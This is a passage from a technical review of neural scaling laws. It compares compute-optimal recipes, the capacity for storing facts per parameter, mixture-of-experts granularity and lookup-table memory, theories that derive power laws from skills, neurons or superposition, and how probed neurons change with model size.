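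For ten times the computation, Kaplan and colleagues recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and using 1.8 times as much text, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended multiplying both by about 3.2. Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the parameters and normally falls during a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning-rate schedule for every run and measured some losses partway through it, which made short training look worse than it is.

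To test their advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens with a similar amount of compute. A replication attempt, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), questioned the confidence intervals reported for the fitted formula, but about 20 training tokens per parameter became the standard rule of thumb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio minimizes the loss only for a fixed training budget. Developers now often train small models on far more text than the ratio suggests, because they are cheaper to run.

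Neither law can show which parts of a model matter, because N counts every parameter equally, whether it is in an attention head or a feed-forward layer. Kaplan and colleagues found that this simplification loses little accuracy, since a model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Even a 3% gap matters, because by their formula it takes nearly 50% more parameters to lower the loss by that much. But very different arrangements of parts can fit almost the same curve.

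The loss also combines all abilities into one number. If half of a test set is encyclopedia text and half is code, a model with a loss of 1.5 on the encyclopedia text and 2.5 on the code has the same average loss, 2.0, as a model with those two losses swapped. The law can't distinguish these models, even though the first is much better at facts and the second at programming.

### More parameters for facts, more data for code

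*Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) fits separate curves for two skills, answering factual questions and writing code. It uses 19 datasets and measures the loss on the correct answer instead of on general text.

They started with a fixed computing budget. Training takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations, so a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations can train a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, or one with 200 million parameters on 5 billion. They trained models of different sizes on the same budget, plotted loss against model size and fitted a parabola, whose lowest point gives the best model size for that skill and budget. They repeated this for nine budgets, the largest 500 times the smallest.

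The best model for factual questions was larger and trained on less text than the best model for total loss, while the best model for code was smaller and trained on more text. Roberts and colleagues formed this hypothesis on one set of datasets and confirmed it on a held-out set.

The training text could have caused the difference, since 58% of it was rich in facts and only 20% was code. Roberts and colleagues therefore varied both shares widely at the smallest budget. Adding more text relevant to a skill raised the best model size for that skill. But when each skill had the same share of relevant text, the best model for factual questions still had substantially more parameters than the best model for code. The two best sizes were equal only when the training text contained about 2.1 times as much code as factual material.

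Facts may be harder to compress than code. A programming idiom recurs in thousands of files, so one rule can cover all of them, whereas knowing one person's birthday doesn't help predict anyone else's.

These results also show how much a scaling law for total loss depends on the text used to measure the loss. The curves for two sets of ordinary web text closely followed the curve for factual questions, while the curve for a collection of code followed the one for coding questions. At the smallest compute budget, changing the text used for measurement changed the estimated best model size by more than 30%, and by almost 50% for some training mixtures. The difference shrank with larger budgets but was still over 10% at the three largest.

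Roberts and colleagues used code as a stand-in for reasoning, and other kinds of reasoning may scale differently. They also tested the effect of the training mixture only on very small models. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that different abilities can follow different scaling laws.

### How many facts fit in a parameter

If facts resist compression, a model's size should limit how many it can hold. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) measured this limit by training models on biographies of invented people. The facts were random, so a model could not guess them, and the researchers could calculate exactly how much information the facts contained.

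Models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters could store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter if their training included each fact 1,000 times. No model exceeded 2.3 bits per parameter. With 100 repetitions, the limit was about 1 bit. The depth and width of the model made little difference.

For example, suppose a model has to learn six facts about each of 10 million people, or 60 million facts in all. The number of possible values for each kind of fact in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies is as follows.

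| Fact | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.0 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.6 |
| University | 300 | 8.2 |
| Main subject | 100 | 6.6 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.0 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.0 |

The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible values. Before rounding, the bits add up to 47.6 per person. The model also has to learn which 10 million of 160 million possible names are in use. This adds log₂(160/10) = 4 bits per person, for a total of 51.6 bits per person and 516 million bits for all 10 million people. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models reliably learned nearly everything when they had at least one parameter for every 1.8 bits, so this task needs about 287 million parameters. If each fact appeared only 100 times, the task would need more than 500 million parameters.

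Real training text is less favourable. When seven-eighths of the tokens described other people, too many for the model to learn, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures. Starting every useful passage with a special token reduced the loss to a factor of 2, apparently because the model could then learn which passages were worth storing. For real facts, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorizing everything in the database Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

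### Why another study finds 3.6 bits

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) found a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained small models on sequences of 64 tokens, each chosen at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and each sequence carries 704. They calculated how many fewer bits it takes to describe the data with the trained model than without it, and made the datasets larger until this saving stopped growing.

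| | Allen-Zhu and Li | Morris and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | English biographies of invented people | Random sequences of tokens |
| What counts as stored | Names and facts | Every token |
| How the model has to use it | Give the right fact for a name, in varied wording | Predict the same sequence again |
| Bits per parameter | About 2 | About 3.6 |

The two figures measure different things, although *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* describes the second as a refinement of the first. Morris and colleagues measured raw storage, in a setting where there was nothing to learn except the data. Allen-Zhu and Li measured how many bits of fact a model can attach to names while it also learns to read and write English sentences. They also trained some of the models to answer questions about half of the people, then asked about the other half. The models could mostly answer, so they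 could use the facts and not just recite them.

It isn't clear which of these differences explains the gap. Varied wording doesn't seem to be the cause, because models that saw only one fixed biography per person stored slightly less. The figure of 2 bits per parameter is more relevant for estimating how many facts a model can know. Dividing the example's 516 million bits by 3.6 instead would give 143 million parameters, about half of what Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments suggest.

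The number of bits used to store each parameter has surprisingly little effect on capacity, at least down to 8 bits. Morris and colleagues doubled it from 16 to 32, and the average capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded trained parameters to 8 bits with no noticeable loss of knowledge, but rounding to 4 bits cut the capacity by more than half.

Either figure implies that a model can't memorize most of its training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store about 29 billion bits. If it trains on 15 trillion tokens, as one of the Llama 3 models did, that is about 0.002 bits per token. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, memorization of particular passages rose until the models were full, then fell as they began to learn patterns that also apply to new text. Facts and general skills therefore seem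 to compete for the same capacity, which may be why the best balance between model size and data differs between them.

### Halving the width of an expert

The laws so far treat the model as one component. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, added the size of a smaller component, the expert. They define expert granularity as

G = width of a standard feed-forward layer / width of one expert

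where width is the number of neurons. At G = 1, an expert is as wide as a standard layer. At G = 2, each expert is half as wide, the layer has twice as many experts, and the router picks twice as many for each token. The total number of neurons and the number that run for each token both stay the same. Only the size of the blocks the router can choose from changes.

They trained over 100 models with up to 3.7 billion parameters and fitted this law:

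L(N, D, G) = c + (g/G^γ + a)/N^α + b/D^β

The fitted values are c = 0.47, g = 2.1, γ = 0.58, a = 18.1, α = 0.115, b = 30.8 and β = 0.147. G appears only in the model-size term because narrower experts helped about equally regardless of the amount of training data.

N is the total number of parameters. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) restates the formula with N as the number of active parameters, those used for each token, but this doesn't fit the published results. For a model with 100 million active parameters and about 4.3 billion in total, Krajewski and colleagues list a loss of 3.13. The formula gives 3.11 with the total number and 3.90 with the active number.

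Take a model with 3 billion parameters in total, trained on 100 billion tokens. N^α is then 12.30, and the data term is 0.744. With experts of standard width, the loss is

0.47 + (2.1 + 18.1)/12.30 + 0.744 = 2.856

Halving the width divides 2.1 by 2^0.58, or 1.495, and the loss becomes

0.47 + (1.405 + 18.1)/12.30 + 0.744 = 2.800

The table continues the calculation for a layer with 64 experts at G = 1.

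| G | Experts in the layer | Experts that run per token | Predicted loss | Gain from the last halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1 | 2.856 | – |
| 2 | 128 | 2 | 2.800 | 0.057 |
| 4 | 256 | 4 | 2.762 | 0.038 |
| 8 | 512 | 8 | 2.737 | 0.025 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 16 | 2.720 | 0.017 |

The first halving lowers the loss by 2%. Getting the same improvement at G = 1 would take 36% more parameters. Each further halving gains about two-thirds as much as the one before. The last gain in the table is hardly larger than the law's typical error of 0.015, so it is much less certain than the first. Even infinitely narrow experts would only match a model with 2.6 times as many parameters.

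Narrower experts also increase the computation needed for routing, because the router has to score every expert for every token. Including this computation, Krajewski and colleagues estimate that the best G rises from 8 for their smallest recommended model to 64 for the largest. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's experts have 3,072 neurons each, which makes G about 9 if a standard layer is four times as wide as the vector it receives. Under the scaling law, the best G for a model of that total size would be about 32. But the law counts only arithmetic, and sending tokens to many small experts on different chips also takes time.

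*The power of fine-grained experts* (2025) suggests why narrow experts help. If a model has to handle three topics in three languages and can use only one expert at a time, it needs nine experts, one for each combination. If it can use two half-width experts at a time, it needs only six, one for each topic and one for each language. The example shows how smaller experts can cover more combinations with the same number of neurons, though real experts may not divide the work so neatly, and earlier sections described only modest specialization in them.

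*Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* fits a law that includes both granularity and the number of active parameters, which none of the earlier laws it compares had combined. But these laws predict total loss, so they can't show whether smaller experts help with facts, reasoning or both.

### Phone books and shortest paths

*Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) also varied the number of experts and measured abilities separately, starting with two artificial tasks. In one, models memorized a phone book of made-up names and numbers, and the researchers recorded the largest book that a model could recall with at least 90% accuracy. In the other, models received the links in a network of 50 points and had to find a shortest path between two of them.

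The size of the phone book a model could memorize depended on its total number of parameters, including those in experts that don't run for a given token. One mixture-of-experts model with 42 million active parameters memorized more than a dense model (one without experts) with ten times as many. Success at finding paths depended mainly on the number of active parameters, and adding experts helped little.

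A proof for one-layer models helps explain the second result. To decide whether a path of two links connects a start and an end, the model has to check whether any point is linked to both. Attention gathers the list of links into one vector before the router chooses an expert. If the vector is too narrow to hold the necessary information, no expert can recover the rest, however many experts the model has. A somewhat wider dense model can solve the problem. The proof doesn't cover models with many layers, which could gather the information in several steps.

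Jelassi and colleagues then trained models on ordinary text and on mathematics.

| Type of test | Mixture-of-experts model against a dense model with the same total parameters |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the world | About equal |
| Common sense | Worse |
| Mathematics | Worse |

A mixture-of-experts model that matches a dense model of the same total size on knowledge does so with far less computation. Among models with equal perplexity, the two designs did about equally well on reasoning, and the mixture-of-experts models did better on knowledge, so their worse performance on mathematics at equal total size doesn't mean that experts are harmful.

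Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with biographies gave similar results for storage. Dense models stored only 1.3 times as much per parameter as models with 32 experts per layer, although the latter used 8.8% of their parameters for any one token. In the example of 10 million people, a model with 32 experts per layer would need about 370 million parameters in total, compared with 287 million for a dense model.

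### When more experts make mathematics worse

In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) found that extra experts can harm reasoning. They trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer on 125 billion tokens each, and varied how many experts ran for each token.

Adding experts while keeping the number of active experts fixed steadily lowered the training loss. Results on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, and on HellaSwag also kept improving, but results on GSM8K word problems improved at first and then declined. Models trained on a separate mixture rich in Python code showed the same rise and decline on two programming tests. A developer who chose the number of experts by total loss could therefore get a model that is worse at mathematics and programming than one with fewer experts.

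Spreading the training data across more experts is a likely cause. If two experts run for each token and the router divides 125 billion tokens evenly, each of 8 experts in a layer trains on about 31 billion tokens, while each of 256 experts trains on only about 1 billion. A billion tokens may be enough for an expert to store facts but not to learn methods that work on new problems. Reasoning scores peaked near 20 training tokens per total parameter, which for 125 billion tokens means a model with roughly 6 billion parameters. Knowledge scores kept rising beyond that size.

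At the same ratio of tokens to total parameters, models with more active parameters (more experts run per token) were consistently better at reasoning. This agrees with the shortest-path results.

Nakamura and colleagues checked whether later steps could make up for having too many experts. In one test, each model wrote 128 answers to every GSM8K problem, and they took the most common one. In another, they trained the models further with rewards for correct answers. Both methods raised scores overall, but models with too many experts still did worse than those with fewer.

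Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that more training data might remove the decline, because every expert would then see more text. The result is therefore better evidence about how to divide limited data than about a permanent limit on mixture-of-experts models. Their architecture also had no shared experts, which are experts that run for every token.

The two studies disagree on what counts as reasoning. Jelassi and colleagues classify HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a short passage, as a test of common-sense reasoning, while Nakamura and colleagues classify it as memorization. They agree most clearly on general-knowledge questions and mathematics, so "memory" and "reasoning" are best read as labels for those tests.

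### A lookup table that improves reasoning

If experts are mainly useful for storing information, a simpler kind of storage might be more efficient. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) at DeepSeek and Peking University tested this idea in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* by adding a module called Engram, essentially a very large table of vectors.

At certain layers, Engram uses a fixed formula to turn the last few tokens of the text, such as "New" and "York", into row numbers in the table. It fetches the vectors in those rows and compares them with the residual stream to produce a gate between 0 and 1, which is close to 0 if the vectors don't suit the context. Engram multiplies the vectors by the gate and, after a little further processing, adds them to the stream. Finding a row takes almost no computation, so the table can grow without increasing the computation per token.

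Cheng and colleagues then asked how to divide a model's inactive parameters, those that don't run for a given token, between experts and the table. They kept the total parameters, the active parameters and the training computation fixed. As the table's share grew, the loss followed a U-shaped curve. For a model with 9.9 billion parameters, the loss was 1.7248 with experts alone and 1.7109 when the table got about 20% of the inactive parameters. The best share was between 20% and 25% at both budgets they tried. With 60% in the table, the loss was about the same as with experts alone, and beyond that the model got worse.

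They went on to train a model with 27 billion parameters and compared it with a mixture-of-experts model of the same size and cost.

| Test | Gain from Engram, in points |
|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 3.4 |
| General knowledge in Chinese (CMMLU) | 4.0 |
| Varied reasoning problems (BBH) | 5.0 |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 3.7 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 3.0 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 2.4 |

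The table of stored vectors clearly helped with more than recall. Its largest gain was on a reasoning test, although one would expect such a table to help mostly with knowledge. The order of the gains means little, because points on different tests aren't directly comparable.

Cheng and colleagues argue that a model without a table spends its early layers working out what common phrases refer to. The table supplies this information directly, which leaves more layers for other work. Their evidence comes from the logit lens and from comparing the layers of models with and without the table. The table also seems to free attention heads from tracking nearby words, since the score on a test of finding several items in a long text rose from 84.2 to 97.0.

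The original contrast between memory and reasoning was therefore too simple. Adding experts did little for reasoning in the earlier studies, but adding a different kind of memory improved it by taking over work from the rest of the model.

### The best design and the location of an ability

Nakamura and colleagues plot success on particular tasks against the number of experts, which comes close to the kind of law that Xiao and colleagues' suggestion requires. But because every point on such a curve is a different model, the curves show which design learns a task best and can't show which parts of a trained model the ability depends on.

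Adding Engram's table raised scores on reasoning tests, but the table only returns fixed vectors and doesn't combine premises or carry out steps. The rest of the model must do most of the reasoning, so the fact that a component improves an ability doesn't show that the ability is located there.

Attention layers can evidently store facts without feed-forward layers. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models that had no feed-forward layers, and after 1,000 exposures to each fact, these models stored about 2 bits per parameter, roughly the same as ordinary models. After only 100 exposures, they stored at least 1.5 times less than ordinary models. Feed-forward layers may therefore help models learn facts faster without being necessary for storing them.

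Allen-Zhu and Li also removed the last layer from some trained models that were storing nearly as many facts as they could. If a 20-layer model kept each fact in a single layer and divided the facts evenly among layers, 95% of them should remain, but sometimes far fewer did. The researchers compare the model to a safe with combination locks, where all the parts have to work together. However, removing a layer can also prevent a model from retrieving facts stored in other layers, so this result doesn't prove that the missing facts were spread across layers.

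The capacity of a phone-book model grows with its total number of parameters. This would happen if each expert stored its own share of the entries, but also if several experts in different layers stored each entry jointly. A researcher could distinguish these more directly by switching off one expert at a time and recording which numbers the model can no longer produce correctly. If each expert stores its own entries, switching off different experts in a layer should remove different numbers, and restoring an expert's output for just the affected names should bring their numbers back. If experts in different layers store entries jointly, the same numbers should be lost whichever of those experts is switched off.

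## Theories that derive scaling laws from a model's parts

The formulas for facts, experts and total loss came from fitting curves to the results of trained models. Several theories instead derive the power law from assumptions about what a model's parts do. If one of these theories is right, researchers might be able to infer from a loss curve how large a component each ability needs.

### Skills learned in order of use

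Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a model's knowledge consists of separate units, which they call quanta. A unit could be a fact, an algorithm or a basic skill. They make three assumptions:

1. A model has either learned a skill or not, and its loss depends only on which skills it has learned.
2. Models learn the most used skills first.
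3. The k-th most used skill helps with a share of predictions proportional to 1/k^(1+α). Word frequencies follow a similar pattern, known as Zipf's law.

Suppose each prediction needs only one skill, and lacking that skill always adds the same amount to the loss. After a model has learned n skills, its excess loss (the loss above the floor) is proportional to the share of predictions that need a missing skill:

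1/(n+1)^(1+α) + 1/(n+2)^(1+α) + … ≈ 1/(α × n^α)

The excess loss therefore falls as n^(−α). The table shows an example with α = 0.5, where each missing skill adds 2 to the loss.

| Skills learned | Predictions that need a missing skill | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23.6% | 0.47 |
| 100 | 7.6% | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 2.4% | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.8% | 0.02 |

Michaud and colleagues assume that every skill takes up the same number of parameters, C, so a model with N parameters learns N/C skills and its excess loss falls as N^(−α). They also assume that a model must see a fixed number of examples of each skill to learn it. The n-th skill appears in a share of examples proportional to 1/n^(1+α), so D examples are enough for about D^(1/(1+α)) skills, and the excess loss falls as D^(−α/(1+α)). With α = 0.5, the exponents are 0.5 for parameters and 0.33 for data.

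They tested the theory on a forerunner of the parity tasks that Michaud later used to study narrow AI. Each input had 100 random bits and a marker for one of 500 subtasks. Each subtask depended on its own set of three bits, and subtask frequencies followed the power law with α = 0.4. As networks grew or trained for longer, the loss on each subtask dropped suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. The measured exponents matched the theory less well. For training steps, the exponent was 0.45, while the theory predicts 0.29.

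### The skills of a small language model

In six Pythia models, Michaud and colleagues found that loss fell as a power of model size with an exponent of 0.083, though a seventh, larger model did not fit the trend. If the theory is right, how often these models use a skill should fall as k^(−1.083), where k is the skill's rank from most to least used.

To look for the skills, the researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly. For each token, they computed the gradient, which shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss on that token. They then grouped tokens with similar gradients, reasoning that the model uses the same internal parts to predict them. Many of the groups made sense. In one, for example, the model had to continue a numbered sequence. The size of the kth-largest group fell as k^(−1.24), with an uncertainty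 of at least 0.2 in the exponent.

This is a weak test, although Michaud and colleagues found the result encouraging. A value of 1.24 ± 0.2 allows α to be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.44, which includes both the 0.083 from Pythia and the value of about 0.34 that Hoffmann and colleagues got from a formula with a floor. When Michaud and colleagues applied the same method to the parity task, where the true exponent was 1.4, they got about 1.1, which would mean an α of 0.1 instead of 0.4.

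The assumption that skills are all-or-nothing is also doubtful for language, and Michaud and colleagues call it probably their riskiest. On most tokens, the loss improved at several model sizes rather than just one, which could mean that most predictions draw on many skills or that models learn gradually. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) adds that the groups often don't correspond to interpretable skills, and that the theory usually treats skills as independent.

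*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) drops the assumption that skills are independent. In its model, a network next learns the available skill with the highest ratio of demand to difficulty. Demand is the share of examples that need the skill, and difficulty depends on what the network has already learned. For instance, computing x⁸ is easier for a network that can already square numbers.

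They tested this on parity tasks in which a "child" task combined the answer to a "parent" task with a parity of its own. Networks learned the parent tasks first when child tasks appeared 1.1 times as often, but learned most of the child tasks first, apparently by computing the answers directly, when child tasks appeared five times as often. The same ability can therefore be a small addition to an existing component or a separate component, depending on the training data.

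### Neurons shared among subtasks

In the quantization model, a larger network learns more skills. Song, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Resource Model for Neural Scaling Laws*, suggest instead that a larger network performs the same subtasks with more neurons for each. They propose that the loss on a subtask is inversely proportional to the number of neurons it gets, and that a network keeps the proportions between subtasks constant as it widens:

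if N becomes a × N, then Nᵢ becomes a × Nᵢ

Here N is the total number of neurons and Nᵢ is the number that serve subtask i. If a network divides 1,000 neurons among three subtasks as 600, 300 and 100, a network with 2,000 neurons would divide them as 1,200, 600 and 200. The loss on each subtask would halve. If the total loss is the sum of these losses, it would halve too, so it is proportional to 1/N.

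The evidence comes from very small problems. Song and colleagues trained networks to compute x², with a penalty on large weights that left unneeded neurons inactive. As they put more emphasis on accuracy, the networks used more neurons, and the error fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number in use. In another experiment, a network squared two numbers at once, and errors on one counted three times as much as errors on the other. The more heavily weighted task got about 2.35 times as many neurons, and this ratio stayed nearly constant as the total number in use grew.

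They suggest that the network may keep constant proportions because doing so is optimal. In this experiment, the best division would minimize 3/N₁ + 1/N₂ for a given total, which gives a ratio of √3, or about 1.73. The network's ratio was constant but differed from this value. The rule about wider networks is also an extrapolation, because each curve of error against neurons came from networks with layers of the same size that differed only in how many neurons they used.

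To apply the theory to language models, Song and colleagues assume that depth grows in proportion to width and that the number of neurons serving each subtask depends only on width. The number of parameters is roughly proportional to width² × depth, and therefore to width³. A loss proportional to 1/width then falls as the number of parameters to the power −1/3. The magnitude of this exponent is very close to Hoffmann and colleagues' 0.34, though Song and colleagues acknowledge that the match could be pure coincidence.

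In the quantization model, a skill takes the same number of parameters in every network that has it, while in the resource model, the component behind each subtask grows with the network. Both theories can produce a power law with an exponent of 1/3.

### Features that overlap

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) derive the scaling law from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. They trained a toy network to compress a long list of features, some common and others rare, into a vector of m numbers and rebuild the list. They controlled how many features the network represented by changing how training adjusted the length of the vector for each feature.

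With weak superposition, the network gives roughly the m most common features their own directions and loses the rest. The excess loss is proportional to the total frequency of the lost features, so it falls as m^(−α) if frequencies follow the power law in the quantization model. With strong superposition, every feature has a direction, and the loss comes from interference, which grows with the square of the overlap between two directions.

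Geometry limits how small these overlaps can be. For F directions of length 1 in m dimensions, where F is at least m, the smallest possible average squared overlap is

(F − m) / (m × (F − 1))

For the earlier example of five topics in two neurons, this lower bound on the average is 0.375, which the pentagon achieves. With 50,000 features, the bound is about 0.00098 in 1,000 dimensions and 0.00048 in 2,000. When there are far more features than dimensions, the bound is close to 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions, so doubling the width roughly halves the minimum interference.

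The theory therefore predicts that the loss due to limited width falls as 1/m, an exponent of 1, for a wide range of feature frequencies. The exponent differs when the frequencies are very uneven. In the toy network, it was roughly 2α once α exceeded 0.5.

Liu and colleagues compared this prediction with four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and its row in the model's final matrix as the feature's direction. The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, slightly below the predicted 1. They also inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 for the Chinchilla models.

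The match is good, but larger models in these families are usually deeper as well as wider, so the fitted exponent may include the benefit of extra depth. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the measurements support an interpretation of the final matrix but don't show what determines the loss in the rest of the network. It suggests testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when width or feature statistics change.

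A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can't have 50,000 perpendicular directions in a residual stream with a few thousand dimensions, even if every neuron represents a single feature. The dispute over polysemantic neurons therefore doesn't settle whether this theory is right.

### Three exponents that may not depend on the data

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, add training time and depth:

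L = c₁/τ^(1/3) + c₂/width + c₃/depth + floor

Here τ is training time, adjusted for the learning rate, and the depth term reflects the averaging of errors across layers. Doubling both width and depth multiplies the number of parameters by eight and halves the width and depth terms, so this part of the loss falls with an exponent of 1/3 in the number of parameters. The resource model gives the same exponent, but here depth contributes to it. Widening models of fixed depth could distinguish the two derivations. In Liu and Gore's formula, the loss would level off at a value that depends on the depth, whereas Song and colleagues conjecture that current models are already deep enough that extra layers would not help.

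Liu and Gore argue that the exponents are the same for all current language models, while the training data and details of the architecture affect only the coefficients c₁, c₂ and c₃. They found that the formula fits the Pythia and Chinchilla models well. A third family, Farseer, can't be used to test the width and depth terms separately because its widths are exactly proportional to its depths. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) supports part of the argument with a toy model in which mixing features breaks the usual link between the data and the speed of learning.

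If Liu and Gore are right, the exponent would be the same regardless of how many skills a model has or how large they are, so researchers can't infer either from it. Liu and Gore describe this universality as a hypothesis that needs more testing.

### One exponent fits many component sizes

A loss exponent wouldn't fix component size even if the quantization model were right. Suppose the excess loss falls as n^(−α) after n skills, as before, but the k-th skill costs k^δ parameters instead of a constant number. The first n skills then cost

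N = 1^δ + 2^δ + … + n^δ ≈ n^(1+δ) / (1+δ)

so n grows as N^(1/(1+δ)), and the excess loss falls as

N^(−α/(1+δ))

Minniti and colleagues derive the same relation, though their experiments assume that δ is zero. A measured exponent gives only the ratio α/(1+δ). The four pairs of α and δ in the table all give an exponent of 0.34. They are illustrations, since nobody has measured δ in a large language model.

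| δ | α | Cost of the 1,000th skill compared with the first | Increase in skills from ten times the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.17 | 0.03 times | 100 times |
| 0 | 0.34 | The same | 10 times |
| 1 | 0.68 | 1,000 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 | 1.02 | 1,000,000 times | 2.2 times |

The loss curves have the same shape in every row, even though the rarest skills are very small in one row and very large in another. δ can be negative if later skills are smaller because they reuse earlier ones.

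Even if we knew δ, we would not know the absolute size of a skill. If δ is zero, the exponent is the same whether each skill takes 1,000 parameters or a million. The size affects only the height of the curve, which also depends on how much each missing skill adds to the loss.

### Adding the data exponent

How loss falls with more data could distinguish the pairs. If every skill takes the same number of examples to learn, whatever that number is, the data exponent is α/(1+α), which doesn't include δ. For the four rows of the table it would be 0.15, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.50. Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Frontiers*, reach the same result in different notation. In their theory, the parameter exponent is the product of a term for the data and a term for how efficiently the architecture uses its parameters, while the data exponent depends only on the data.

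Current measurements are too imprecise to estimate δ reliably. Liu and Gore list two data exponents for the Chinchilla models, 0.28 from the original paper and 0.37 from a replication. The δ is 0.14 using the original data exponent with its parameter exponent of 0.34, but 0.68 using the replication's data exponent with its parameter exponent of 0.35. The 1,000th skill would need about 3 times as many parameters as the first if δ is 0.14, and over 100 times as many if it is 0.68.

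Rare skills may also take more examples to learn than common ones. Minniti and colleagues allow for this with another unknown, δ_D, which changes the data exponent to α/(1+α+δ_D). That leaves three unknowns and only two exponents to determine them. Combining the laws for parameters and data doesn't remove the problem. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes that the separate derivations don't determine a unique joint formula.

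### Predicting the data exponent from text

The data exponent may have nothing to do with separate skills. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict it without assuming anything about neurons or skills. Their theory uses two properties of text:

- The correlation between tokens n places apart weakens as n^(−β).
- The uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n tokens, approaches its floor as n^(−γ).

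A correlation estimated from P tokens of training text has a random error of about P^(−1/2). A model can therefore detect correlations only up to the distance at which n^(−β) is as small as this error, which grows as P^(1/(2β)). If the model quickly learns to use all the text within that distance, the excess loss falls as

P^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, Cagnetta and colleagues measured β = 0.88 and γ = 0.325, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185. Training on ten times as much text should therefore let a model use about 3.7 times as much context and cut its excess loss by 35%. For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141.

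They then trained small transformers on different amounts of each text, and the losses fell at about the predicted rates. The theory also predicts how the loss at each context length depends on the amount of data. After rescaling by β and γ, the curves for different context lengths nearly coincided. This is a demanding test because the researchers did not adjust β or γ to fit the loss curves. They did estimate γ from trained models, since counting long stretches of text directly is infeasible, but several architectures gave similar values. The models in these experiments could use only a few tens of tokens of context, so it is unclear whether the theory holds for current models, which train on trillions of tokens.

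These exponents are well below Liu and Gore's 1/3. Liu and Gore suggest that the statistics of the text control early training, when a model's predictions are still spread over many tokens, and that their own law takes over later. *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, which Cagnetta and colleagues mention, found power-law loss curves on artificial data without an explicit power law, such as random walks on graphs. This is evidence against any theory that needs a power law in the data.

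If Cagnetta and colleagues are right, models with quite different internal parts can share a data exponent, so calculating α and δ from it would give meaningless numbers.

### Measuring the size of each skill

The more reliable way to find δ is to measure skills one at a time. A researcher would identify many skills in one model, count how often each comes up, and find how many parameters each requires. Plotting parameter count against frequency rank on logarithmic axes would give δ as the slope. Comparing models of different sizes would also test the resource model, in which the component for each subtask should grow in proportion to the network. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) models how features compete for individual neurons, which is a step toward this kind of measurement.

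Minniti and colleagues tried something similar on a small transformer that turns numerals into English number names, such as 346 into "three hundred forty six". They used its training history to identify candidate skills and estimated how much of the feed-forward layers changed as the network learned each one. The skills it learned later tended to be rarer and to involve more of the network, so δ may be positive. But they call their estimate of difficulty a simple proxy and have not applied the method to natural language.

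Even a precise δ would describe only the parameters each skill adds, which can be far fewer than the parameters it uses. Suppose a network uses 900 parameters to square numbers and another 100 to compute x⁸ from the result. The scaling law's count for x⁸ would include only the 100 added parameters, but an ablation study would show that x⁸ depends on all 1,000.

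## How neurons and circuits change as models grow

Researchers can count the components that carry a skill in models of several sizes, instead of inferring the skill's size from a loss curve. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues did this with their k-sparse probes, which read at most k neurons. They looked for more than 100 properties of text in seven Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The properties included a text's language or programming language, a word's part of speech, compound words such as "social security", and facts about people, such as their occupation.

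### Different patterns behind the average

Larger models needed fewer neurons per property on average, but the average combines several patterns.

| Change with model size | Examples | Suggested explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A single neuron for the property appears only in larger models | Facts about people, some programming languages | Small models spend their neurons on more useful properties |
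| One broad neuron gives way to several narrow ones | Text in capital letters | A larger model can treat abbreviations, constants in code and shouting separately |
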